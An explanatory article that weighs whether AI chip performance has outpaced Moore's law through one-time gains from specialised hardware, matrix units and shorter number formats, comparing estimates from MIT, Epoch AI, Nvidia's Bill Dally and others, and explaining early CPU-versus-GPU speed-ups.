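# One-time gains in AI hardware from specialised chips and low-precision numbers, and the growth rate that remains

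## What is the argument that AI hardware's fast growth cannot last?

AI hardware means the chips that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images for video games. Others, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are built specifically for machine learning. For more than a decade, the speed of AI chips has grown faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Part of this extra growth came from changes that engineers can make only a limited number of times. They moved neural networks from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to GPUs, added circuits dedicated to multiplying blocks of numbers, and switched to numbers with fewer bits, which need less silicon to multiply.

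The argument is that specialised chips and low-precision numbers provide one-time gains, and that once engineers have exhausted them, chips will improve more slowly. The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee.

### Transistors, FLOP and matrix multiplication

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A chip is a piece of silicon with many transistors, tens of billions on a current AI chip, wired into circuits that store numbers or do arithmetic. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and measure its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. One chip running at a thousand trillion FLOP/s would need about 250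 to 1,300 years to do that much arithmetic.

Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has a grid of adjustable numbers, called weights, and computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so one pass through it takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. Training repeats this over an enormous number of examples, and after each batch it runs similar multiplications backwards through the layers to work out how to adjust the weights.

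The multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do thousands of them at once. In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*, a writer who signs as Brian treats this parallelism as the main source of progress in AI hardware and complains that people bring up Moore's law far too often. Brian argues that most of the improvement came from how designers organised the chip and had little to do with transistor size.

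### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, calculated in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a chip should have to minimise the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The cheapest number was then about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore extended this trend to 1975 and predicted 65,000 components. The trend was based on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The trend held up, and in 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is 41% a year, or a factor of 32 in ten years.

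Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a chip at an acceptable cost. Doubling the number of transistors does not automatically double a chip's speed, though for about three decades it seemed to, because a different regularity also held.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink the standard type of transistor. If a manufacturer cuts every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their old values, the transistor takes up about half the area and switches about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is capacitance (how much charge the circuit has to move per volt), V is voltage and f is the clock frequency (the number of steps the chip takes per second). C falls to 0.7 of its old value, V² falls to about 0.5 and f rises to about 1.4, so power falls by about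 half. Because power and area fall by the same proportion, the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

Under ideal Dennard scaling, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, each about 40% faster, for the same total power. A program written for the old chip ran faster on the new one without being changed. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, notes that the industry never followed the scaling rules completely, but that for thirty years designers could count on improvements in the technology to solve their problems.

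Dennard scaling stopped around 2005 because manufacturers could no longer keep lowering the supply voltage. The voltage at which a transistor switches on, and the current that leaks through it when it is off, did not shrink along with its dimensions. At a fixed supply voltage, if the clock still speeds up by a factor of 1.4, each smaller transistor draws as much power as the old one in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the heat per square millimetre rises by about 40%. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026), a chip that keeps gaining transistors without Dennard scaling will eventually melt, because the heat cannot escape fast enough. Intel cancelled two processor designs in 2004 after running into this limit, and clock speeds have hardly changed since the middle of that decade.

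Transistor counts kept growing, but designers now had to get speed from how they arranged the transistors, first by putting several processor cores on one chip and then by specialising whole chips for one kind of work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes specialisation as a workable path "at least temporarily". According to the paper, GPU gains have generally come with higher power use and prices, unlike CPU gains in the Dennard years.

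### Aschenbrenner's version

The argument that AI hardware's fast growth cannot last is one bullet point in an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The chapter argues that AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. It measures progress in factors of ten of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. The essay forecasts growth of about five factors of ten in the four years after GPT-4 and more than ten factors of ten over the decade. Moore's law at its fastest gave 1 to 1.5 factors of ten per decade.

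Aschenbrenner expects slower gains from all three drivers of AI's current rapid progress, which are better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. Spending on a single computing cluster may reach $100 billion or $1 trillion by 2030, and after that it cannot grow much faster than the economy. Research on algorithms will run short of easy discoveries and new people to hire, although he calls this the hardest part to predict.

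Aschenbrenner's examples of one-time hardware gains are the move from CPUs to GPUs, the adaptation of chips to Transformers (the neural network design behind today's language models) and the drop from 64-bit and 32-bit numbers to the 8-bit format on Nvidia's H100 chip. He writes that chips will probably be totally specialised by the end of the decade, "without much further beyond-Moore's law gains possible".

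Aschenbrenner uses the coming slowdown as a reason to expect human-level AI soon, or else possibly not for a long time. Nobody knows how much compute human-level AI requires. But if compute is growing quickly now and will grow more slowly later, the required amount is more likely to be reached during the current fast growth than in any single later decade.

The bullet point doesn't estimate how large the hardware gains were, and it treats Moore's law as the minimum growth rate. In a shorter version that has circulated since 2024, the only gains mentioned are the moves from CPUs to GPUs and from 64-bit to 8-bit numbers, after which progress returns to "the baseline". That wording is vaguer but arguably safer, since the rate at which chips improve without one-time gains may differ from the rate at which transistor counts once doubled.

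### A level and a growth rate

A one-time gain raises a chip's speed permanently, but it raises the growth rate, the percentage by which speed rises each year, only in the years when the gain is being made. Brian illustrates this with a power station that uses all its electricity to run a giant flashlight, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Removing the flashlight would increase the supply enormously, but that gain could be made only once.

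The arithmetic is short. Let b be the baseline, written as a yearly multiplier, so that 1.20 means 20% a year. Let G be the total size of the one-time gain and T the number of years over which engineers collect it. While they are collecting it,

yearly growth = b × G^(1/T)

and afterwards yearly growth is b again.

Going from 64-bit to 8-bit numbers halves their length three times. If each halving doubled a chip's speed, the chip would become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times faster. Spread over ten years, that gain would multiply speed by 8^(1/10), or about 1.23, each year. If the underlying growth rate were 20% a year, the combined yearly factor would be 1.20 × 1.23, or about 1.48, so speed would grow about 48% a year for that decade.

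By the end of the first decade, chips are about fifty times as fast as at the start. That includes an eightfold gain that is permanent but does not recur. In the second decade, chips improve only about sixfold, at the baseline rate. Someone who extends the first decade's trend will expect another fiftyfold improvement, which is too high by a factor of eight, the size of the one-time gain.

How quickly a one-time gain arrives matters as much as its size. With the same eightfold gain, hardware improves by a factor of 1.82 a year if the gain arrives within five years, but only 1.33 if it takes twenty. A growth record alone therefore cannot show how much of the growth is temporary. Finding that out requires measuring the separate gains inside the chips. Gains that occur at the same time are simple to combine because their factors multiply. But when a new gain starts as an old one finishes, the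 growth rate stays up, and a series of one-time improvements looks like a steady trend.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Improvement over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48 (baseline of 1.20 plus the eightfold gain) | 1.8 years | about 50 times |
| 1.41 (Moore's law, two-year doubling) | 2.0 years | 32 times |
| 1.26 (low end of Aschenbrenner's range for Moore's law) | 3.0 years | 10 times |
| 1.20 (baseline in the example) | 3.8 years | about 6 times |

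### What has to be true

The argument requires that the one-time gains were large, that they are finite, that engineers have nearly used them up, and that baseline growth is slower than recent growth. One can accept some of these claims and reject others.

The argument depends on how large the one-time gains were, which has to be measured. A doubling spread over ten years adds only about 7% a year, and few people would notice when it ended. The computing that goes into the largest AI models has grown roughly threefold a year, but treating all of that growth as hardware progress would overstate the hardware contribution. Aschenbrenner attributes the growth mainly to investment, meaning that companies bought far more chips.

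The limit is clearest for number formats. A 64-bit number can lose half its length six times before a single bit is left, and a chip that calculates with 4-bit numbers has already used four of those halvings. The move from CPUs to GPUs also happens only once. Specialisation in the broad sense is harder to bound, because designers can keep adapting chips as models change. Moore's law complicates the argument. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore credited the first decade of doublings to better photolithography (the printing of circuit patterns with light), larger wafers, improved processes and "circuit and device cleverness". Each such improvement runs out, but the trend lasted because engineers kept finding others. What people now call a baseline is therefore, to some extent, a series of one-time gains that has not yet ended.

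Specialists disagree most openly about whether the current one-time gains have run out. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, holds that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that everything since has been "one-off features". These were 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory beside the chip), a unit for moving data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Dettmers is known for research on shorter number formats, so the judgement that they have no more to offer carries some weight. Dettmers expects any further change to the formats to trade memory use against speed without improving both.

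Dan Fu, who leads the low-level GPU software team at the cloud company Together AI, answered within days. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that programs vastly underuse existing chips, and that designing software and hardware together will bring another factor of ten. The two debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They are partly talking about different quantities. Dettmers's list is mostly about what a chip can do, while Fu's point about underuse is about how much of that capacity real programs use. Better use of existing chips could postpone a slowdown by years, but this gain is also limited, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

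Knowing that a gain must end is little help in predicting when it will, and one version of the argument has already got the timing wrong. Brian concluded soon after GPT-4's release in 2023 that AI progress in general was slowing or about to slow. But Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 grew by about 49% a year.

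How much the end of the one-time gains matters depends on the growth rate that remains. If chip growth falls from 48% a year to the 41% of Moore's law, the loss is modest, with chips improving 32-fold over the next decade instead of 50-fold. At 20% a year, they improve sixfold. Dettmers expects less than that, arguing that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less for moving data out of memory, so extra arithmetic units would sit idle waiting for data. Dettmers and Aschenbrenner agree that the one-time gains are running out, but they disagree widely about how much chips will improve in the decade after that.

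## How much faster than Moore's law has AI hardware improved?

Published estimates of how fast AI chips improve range from 20% to 138% a year, while Moore's law works out at 41%. The estimates conflict less than they seem to because they cover different chips and number formats, and some measure speed per chip while others measure it per dollar. AI hardware has clearly outpaced Moore's law in speed per chip but has roughly kept pace with it in speed per dollar.

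### The main measurements

The most uniform data come from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They collected specifications for 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for datacenters between 2007 and 2025. For each number format, they took the highest speed each chip can reach on paper and fitted the curve

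speed = α × e^(βt)

where t is the year. The yearly growth rate is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit numbers β comes out at about 0.48, so speed grew 62% a year and doubled every 1.43 years. Speed with 32-bit numbers grew 51% a year and doubled every 1.67 years. If one takes only the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit growth rises to 69%.

Growth was much slower for 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need and AI does not. Speed doubled every 2.05 years on GPUs with many 64-bit units and every 3.79 years on GPUs with few. On Nvidia's best chips, 64-bit speed peaked in 2022 and has since fallen, presumably because Nvidia now uses the space for AI arithmetic.

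Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the speed of AI chips at 16-bit precision grew 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Its data cover about 170 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei and other makers. Epoch AI has also measured performance per dollar, once for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and once for the AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025.

The highest estimate is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the version Huang presented at the Computex trade show in 2024, the speed of Nvidia's AI chips rose about 1,000-fold, from 19 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 in 2024.

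| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's law | Speed per chip in the shortest format available, five Nvidia chips | 2016–2024 | 138% | 0.8 years |
| MIT | 16-bit speed per chip, Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.43 years |
| MIT | 32-bit speed per chip, same GPUs | 2007–2025 | 51% | 1.67 years |
| MIT | 64-bit speed per chip, same GPUs in two groups | 2008–2025 | 20% and 40% | 3.79 and 2.05 years |
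| Epoch AI | 16-bit speed per chip, many makers, matrix units counted separately | 2016–2025 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Operations × bits per dollar, chips weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| MIT | 16-bit speed per dollar, Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | 32-bit speed per dollar, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Moore's law | Transistors per chip | since 1975 | 41% | 2.0 years |

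### Why the estimates differ

The MIT researchers give two reasons why their 16-bit rate is much higher than Epoch AI's. One is that Epoch AI's dataset gives weight to devices that few people use for AI, while most companies that train models buy Nvidia's datacenter GPUs.

The other reason is that the two trends treat matrix units differently. These are circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The MIT trend uses the speed of a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units up to that point and of its matrix units afterwards, so it includes the jump from one to the other. Epoch AI keeps the two in separate series. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s on its matrix units and about 130 trillion on its ordinary ones. The MIT researchers defend combining them by arguing that both kinds of unit take up the same limited space on the chip, so a designer can trade one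 for the other.

Both approaches are reasonable. The pooled trend describes the improvement buyers got, while the separate series come closer to what would have happened without the jump. Epoch AI's series are not fully separate, however, because its table lists the B200 at the same 2,200 trillion FLOP/s under both headings, which must be the speed of its matrix units.

In the same table, the speed of matrix units alone rose from about 125 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s in the V100 of 2017, the first Nvidia chip to have them, to 2,500 trillion in the B300 of 2025. This 20-fold increase works out to about 44% a year. That is only slightly faster than Moore's law, even though the B300 has two dies and the V100 had one.

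Google's AI chips have improved well above the pace of Moore's law. In his slides for *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy lists 16-bit speeds of 46 trillion FLOP/s for the TPU v2 and 2,300 trillion for the TPU v7, a 50-fold gain. Since the TPU v2 dates from May 2017, growth was at least 57% a year. Both chips have matrix units and both figures use the same 16-bit format, so adding matrix units or lowering precision can't explain the increase. Google did add liquid cooling and put several dies in each package. Growth this fast is evidently possible without new formats or new kinds of arithmetic unit, at least while chips can also get bigger and hotter. Hennessy is still pessimistic about future growth, and writes that the easy gains from specialised chips are "largely harvested".

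Number formats account for another part of the spread. Nvidia's datacenter GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the MIT researchers used the 32-bit speed of older chips instead, and their 16-bit trend therefore includes one halving of number length. Huang's law includes two, because it compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200. It also counts sparsity, a feature that doubles the quoted speed by skipping multiplications by zero. Sparsity works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, a condition many programs cannot meet.

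With 16-bit numbers and without skipping zeros, the B200 does about 2,200 trillion FLOP/s, 116 times as much as the P100. That is growth of 81% a year instead of 138%. The MIT researchers object to mixing formats mainly because it distorts forecasts, since numbers cannot keep getting shorter.

### Speed per dollar

Chips have become more expensive as well as faster, so speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed per chip. The MIT researchers find that speed per dollar grew 41% a year with 16-bit numbers, which is the rate of Moore's law, and 31% with 32-bit numbers. They quote Epoch AI's rate as 30% for both formats. For 32-bit numbers, the two groups differ by 23 percentage points on speed per chip but by only one point on speed per dollar.

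Prices are the weakest part of these data. Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its best datacenter chips, large customers negotiate their own terms, and the MIT researchers left out a third of their GPUs because they could not find reliable prices.

Epoch AI's older study supports the same conclusion. Among the 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Among the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers were known to use, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspects that part of the difference comes from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time.

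These figures weaken the premise, which Aschenbrenner shares, that hardware has been far outpacing Moore's law. Chip speed has, but the speed a company could buy with a fixed budget improved by roughly 30% to 41% a year over the long run. That rate already includes the one-time gains from matrix units and, in the 16-bit figures, from shorter numbers. These gains kept the growth of speed per dollar close to Moore's law, and without them it would have been slower than Moore's law.

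### The 49% figure and the GB300

Epoch AI's more recent figure for performance per dollar, 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), looks like an exception. Unlike the other estimates, it weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, and it measures a chip's performance by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

Multiplying speed by the number of bits is meant to make formats comparable. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 8-bit. Since 1,000 × 16 and 2,000 × 8 are both 16,000, the chip gets the same score either way. If halving the length of a number exactly doubles the speed, the shorter format adds nothing to the measured growth.

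Nvidia's B300 breaks this pattern. According to the MIT researchers, its specifications are 4,500 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, 3.1 times as many. Multiplying trillions of FLOP/s by the number of bits gives a score of 36,000 for 8-bit numbers and 56,000 for 4-bit numbers, so a measure that takes the higher score still increases with the move to shorter numbers.

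Epoch AI does not state which format it used for the GB300, the version of this GPU that Nvidia sells with its own CPU, but judging by the published figures, it was almost certainly the 4-bit one. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, whose score is 19 × 16, or about 300. The GB300's 16-bit speed would give it only about 130 times the P100's score, while the 4-bit speed in the MIT paper gives about 185 times.

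A comparison with the previous model, the GB200, leads to the same conclusion. The two are equally fast with 16-bit numbers, yet Epoch AI gives the GB300 about 32% more performance per dollar. If Epoch AI had used 16-bit speeds, the GB300 would have to cost a quarter less than the GB200. IT-Online reports that the newer generation is 1.5 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Using those speeds would make the GB300 about 13% more expensive, which is much more plausible.

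The GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic accounts for about nine percentage points of the recent growth, because the chip made up more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Fitting a trend to Epoch AI's quarterly table reproduces its figure of 49% a year. Dividing the GB300's entries by 1.5 to remove this advantage lowers the trend to about 40% a year, almost the same as Moore's law. Epoch AI's other common unit, the H100 equivalent, avoids the problem by counting only 8-bit operations.

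Three years is also a short period for measuring a trend, and the 49% is an average over one slow stretch and one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

### Huang's law and Dally's breakdown

The Chipletter, a newsletter on the history of chips, traces Huang's law to a 2018 speech in which Huang said that GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold for Moore's law. A doubling every two years gives less than sixfold in that time. *IEEE Spectrum* named the law, and in 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* applied it to AI, using Nvidia's figure of a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020.

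That figure came from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who has since extended the series and explained the gains. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the top speeds of seven Nvidia chips at running trained models. The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 of 2022 could perform 4,000 trillion, about 1,000 times as many. The largest step was nearly sixfold, from the P100 to the V100, when Nvidia added matrix units.

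Dally divides the 1,000-fold gain into four factors:

- Number formats contributed a factor of 16, as chips went from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.
- Complex instructions contributed 12.5. These include the matrix units, and they let one instruction start many operations.
- Better manufacturing processes, from 28 nm to 5 nm, contributed 2.5.
- Sparsity contributed 2.

Multiplied together, these make exactly 1,000. Removing them one at a time gives the growth that the chips would have had without them.

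| What remains | Gain in ten years | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| All four factors | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| Without number formats | 62.5 | 1.51 |
| Also without complex instructions | 5 | 1.18 |
| Also without sparsity | 2.5 | 1.10 |

By this account, chips that doubled in speed every year would have improved by only 10% a year from better manufacturing alone. Without shorter numbers, they would still have improved by 51% a year, faster than Moore's law, but without complex instructions as well, they would have improved much more slowly than Moore's law. Removing the factors in a different order would change the middle rows but not the last one.

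A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200 and raised the total to 5,000-fold in twelve years. Number formats now account for a factor of 32, because the B200 can use 4-bit numbers, and manufacturing accounts for 3. Complex instructions and sparsity stay at 12.5 and 2. Die size contributes a new factor of 2, because the B200 consists of two dies, each about as large as manufacturers can print. The product of these factors is 4,800, or growth of about 2.03 times a year. Manufacturing alone again gives growth of 10% a year.

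The B200 is five times as fast as the H100 on this measure. Lower-precision numbers contributed a factor of 2, the second die another factor of 2, and better manufacturing only about 1.2.

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, reports that Dally expects the trend to continue, with further gains from simpler number formats, more sparsity and better memory circuits. In the 2024 slides, Dally put the remaining improvement in hardware efficiency from such sources at about tenfold, much less than the 1,250-fold improvement he reported for the previous twelve years.

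As early as 2020, the journalist Joel Hruska doubted that Huang's law would last. According to The Chipletter, he objected that the law depended on Moore's law, that a few years of data were too little to establish it, and that chip makers had been making the easiest improvements first. He proposed waiting until 2030 to see whether it survived. The Chipletter concedes the objection about easy improvements and suggests a weaker law, in which AI chips keep improving faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin.

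In Dally's series, growth in overall speed has slowed only slightly so far, from a factor of about 2.15 a year between 2012 and 2020 to about 2.06 a year between 2020 and 2024.

### Other ways to divide the credit

The 10% at the end of the removal exercise depends on how Dally assigned credit to manufacturing. In a talk for the National University of Singapore's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally explained that the factor of 3 is the improvement in performance per watt. That is a sensible choice for chips with limited power, but it leaves out most of the increase in the number of transistors.

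According to Nvidia's specifications, the chip in the K20X has about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, an 11-fold increase in ten years. The Blackwell GPU has 208 billion, according to Nvidia's Hot Chips (2024) slides, or about 29 times as many as the K20X. If the whole increase in transistors up to the H100 is credited to manufacturing, then manufacturing accounts for a factor of 11 in the 1,000-fold gain, and removing everything else leaves growth of 27% a year.

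Dally's evidence fits either reading. In the Singapore talk, he said that the spacing between the wires on a chip shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the 28 nm and 4 nm processes. But a threefold reduction in both directions fits nine times as many components in the same area.

Matrix units are made of transistors, and so are the extra arithmetic units that shorter numbers make room for. A designer in 2012 who knew all about matrix units and 8-bit numbers still could not have built an H100, because its transistors would not have fit on a chip of that time. When two improvements depend on each other in this way, it is impossible to calculate how much of the result is due to each, and Hruska's first objection is sound on this point.

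The factor of 16 for number formats is also open to question. Dally allows a factor of 4 each time the length of a number halves, because the energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the length. The MIT researchers note that on actual chips, halving the length usually doubles the speed. Going from 32 to 8 bits takes two halvings, which would give a factor of 4.

The chips' published speeds alone are enough to split the 1,000-fold gain into factors. Epoch AI's table gives 3.9 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X and 67 trillion on the H100, a 17-fold gain. The comparable format on the H100's matrix units is 7.3 times as fast as the chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of the numbers twice more adds a factor of 4, and sparsity adds a factor of 2. These factors also multiply to about 1,000.

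| Source of the gain, 2012–2022 | Dally | Published speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 4 |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 17 |
| Yearly growth from "everything else" alone | 10% | 33% |

The second split is also flawed. Nvidia treats the comparable format on the matrix units as a substitute for 32-bit numbers, but it has only 19 bits, so part of the factor of 7.3 comes from using shorter numbers. The factor of 17 includes any gains from making chips larger and letting them use more power. It also depends on how Nvidia divided transistors between ordinary arithmetic and matrix units. In Epoch AI's table, the B200 is slightly slower than the H100 at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (62 trillion FLOP/s against 67 trillion), despite having far more transistors, because Nvidia used the extra ones for matrix units.

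Dally's factors are also rough. In the 5,000-fold version, Dally explains four of them as ways of doing more work with the same energy: number formats (32-fold), complex instructions (12.5-fold), manufacturing (3-fold) and sparsity (2-fold). Multiplied together, they imply a 2,400-fold gain in energy efficiency, but the figure on Dally's slides is 1,250-fold, about half that.

The two splits give baseline growth rates of 10% and 33% a year from the same chips. Over a decade, hardware would become 2.5 times as fast at the lower rate and 17 times as fast at the higher one. The lower rate is closer to what better manufacturing provides within a fixed power budget, while the higher one also requires chips to keep getting larger and using more power.

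## What was gained by moving from CPUs to GPUs?

When engineers at Intel tuned the same programs for both kinds of chip in 2010, the GPU was 2.5 times as fast as the CPU on average and about four times as fast at matrix multiplication. In 2009, machine-learning researchers had reported that GPUs were up to 70 times as fast. Most of the difference between the two results came from software, because the researchers' CPU programs used only a small part of what the chip could do.

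### Where a CPU's energy goes

A CPU has to run any program and finish each task quickly. Before it can add two numbers, it fetches the instruction from memory, decodes it and reads the numbers from registers, which are small stores beside the arithmetic units. Ordinary programs are full of branches, where the next step depends on an earlier result. Rather than wait for that result, the CPU predicts which way the branch will go and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. It also starts instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, even if that is out of order, and puts the results back in program order afterwards. Large caches hold copies of recently used data, because main memory is much slower than the arithmetic units.

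According to Dally's 2023 slides, one instruction on an out-of-order CPU uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) of energy. The 16-bit integer addition it performs needs 0.032 picojoules, so the whole instruction uses nearly 8,000 times as much energy as the addition.

That ratio is extreme partly because adding short integers takes less energy than almost any other arithmetic. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules on Dally's list, which lowers the ratio to about 70. CPUs also have vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers, spreading the overhead across them.

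GPUs take this sharing much further. The Intel study, *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), compared a four-core Intel CPU with Nvidia's GTX 280, a gaming graphics card. The GTX 280 has 30 processors, each with one unit for fetching instructions and eight arithmetic units. Each instruction applies to 32 numbers, eight at a time over four clock cycles. If one group of 32 has to wait for data from memory, the processor switches to another group, and it can keep up to 32 groups on hand. It therefore doesn't need large caches or circuits for reordering instructions, which leaves space for more arithmetic units.

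| | Intel Core i7-960 (CPU) | Nvidia GTX 280 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors on the chip | 4 | 30 |
| Clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 1.3 GHz |
| Transistors | 0.7 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Data from memory per second | 32 GB | 141 GB |
| Peak speed, 32-bit | 102 billion FLOP/s | 933 billion FLOP/s |
| Measured speed, matrix multiplication | 94 billion FLOP/s | 364 billion FLOP/s |

GPUs still had considerable overhead. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding a GPU instruction and reading its inputs uses 30 picojoules, 20 times as much as the 16-bit multiplication and addition that the instruction performs. Matrix units later removed most of this overhead.

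### One matrix multiplication on both chips

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and about a billion additions. On the Core i7, each vector instruction handles four 32-bit numbers, and multiplying and adding are separate instructions, so the work takes about 500 million arithmetic instructions, plus others to load the data. The CPU fetches, decodes and tracks every instruction, although there is almost nothing to predict or reorder, because the sequence of operations doesn't depend on the numbers and the only branches are at the ends of loops.

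On the GTX 280, one instruction can do both a multiplication and an addition for 32 sets of numbers, so the same job takes about 31 million arithmetic instructions, a sixteenth as many as on the CPU.

Matrix multiplication also needs few reads from external memory if the program is well written. Each number takes part in 1,000 multiplications, so a program can load a small tile of each matrix, keep it close to the arithmetic units and use it many times. By Dally's figures, reading one number from external memory takes about 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from a small memory next to the arithmetic units. CPUs and GPUs both need to reuse data this way to be fast.

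At the speeds that Lee and colleagues measured, the CPU takes about 21 milliseconds for the whole multiplication and the GPU about 5.5. The GPU's peak speed is nine times the CPU's, but it was only 3.9 times as fast because it reached 39% of its peak while the CPU reached 92%. The GPU has twice as many transistors, so it was only about twice as fast per transistor.

Even that advantage almost disappears if the numbers have to be copied to the GPU's memory and back each time. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reports that a multiplication of this size took about 20 milliseconds on a GTX 280 including the transfers, hardly less than the Core i7 would need. The paper attributes all but 0.5% of that time to moving data. The computation's share must have been larger, since 2 billion FLOP take at least 2 milliseconds at the card's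 peak speed, but the paper's remedy was sound. It was to keep the network's weights in the GPU's memory throughout training and send over new examples in large batches.

### Programs that gain little

Lee and colleagues tested 14 programs, all with plenty of work that could run in parallel. The effect of moving from CPUs to GPUs still ranged from a 15-fold speedup to a loss of almost half the speed.

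| Program | GPU speed relative to CPU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 14.9 | The GPU's graphics circuits can look up precomputed answers |
| Fluid simulation | 5.0 | Memory speed, which is 4.4 times as high on the GPU |
| Matrix multiplication | 3.9 | Arithmetic speed |
| Multiplication by a matrix of mostly zeros | 1.9 | Part of the data fits in the CPU's caches but not in the GPU's |
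| Sorting | 0.8 | Small memory on the GPU chip |
| Solving for contact forces in game physics | 0.5 | Waiting for other processors |

A GPU's small cache is a disadvantage in sorting. The program sorts 32-bit numbers a few bits at a time. The CPU's cache has room for 8 bits per pass, so it finishes in four passes. The GPU has only 16 kilobytes of fast memory per processor, which limits it to 4 bits per pass, so it needs eight passes.

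In the physics program, each processor repeatedly finishes a small batch of work and then waits for all the others to finish. Each wait takes a few hundred clock cycles on the CPU and several microseconds on the GPU. Programs with many unpredictable branches also run poorly on the GPU, because it applies each instruction to 32 numbers at once and can't easily treat some of them differently.

Finally, most programs contain some work that has to happen one step at a time. If a fraction s of the original running time can't run in parallel and the GPU speeds up the rest by a factor k, then

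overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Under Amdahl's law, if a program spends 10% of its original running time on work that a GPU can't speed up, even an infinitely fast GPU makes the program only ten times as fast. Neural networks suit GPUs so well because nearly all of their computation is large matrix multiplications, which GPUs can speed up.

### The dispute over 100-fold speed-ups

Raina and colleagues were among the first to train large neural networks on a GPU. They used deep belief networks, an early design trained one layer at a time, and compared a GTX 280 GPU with a dual-core CPU running a highly optimised library for matrix arithmetic. The GPU was 12.9 times as fast on a network with 0.6 million weights and 72.6 times as fast on one with 45 million. Processing a million training examples on the larger network took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU.

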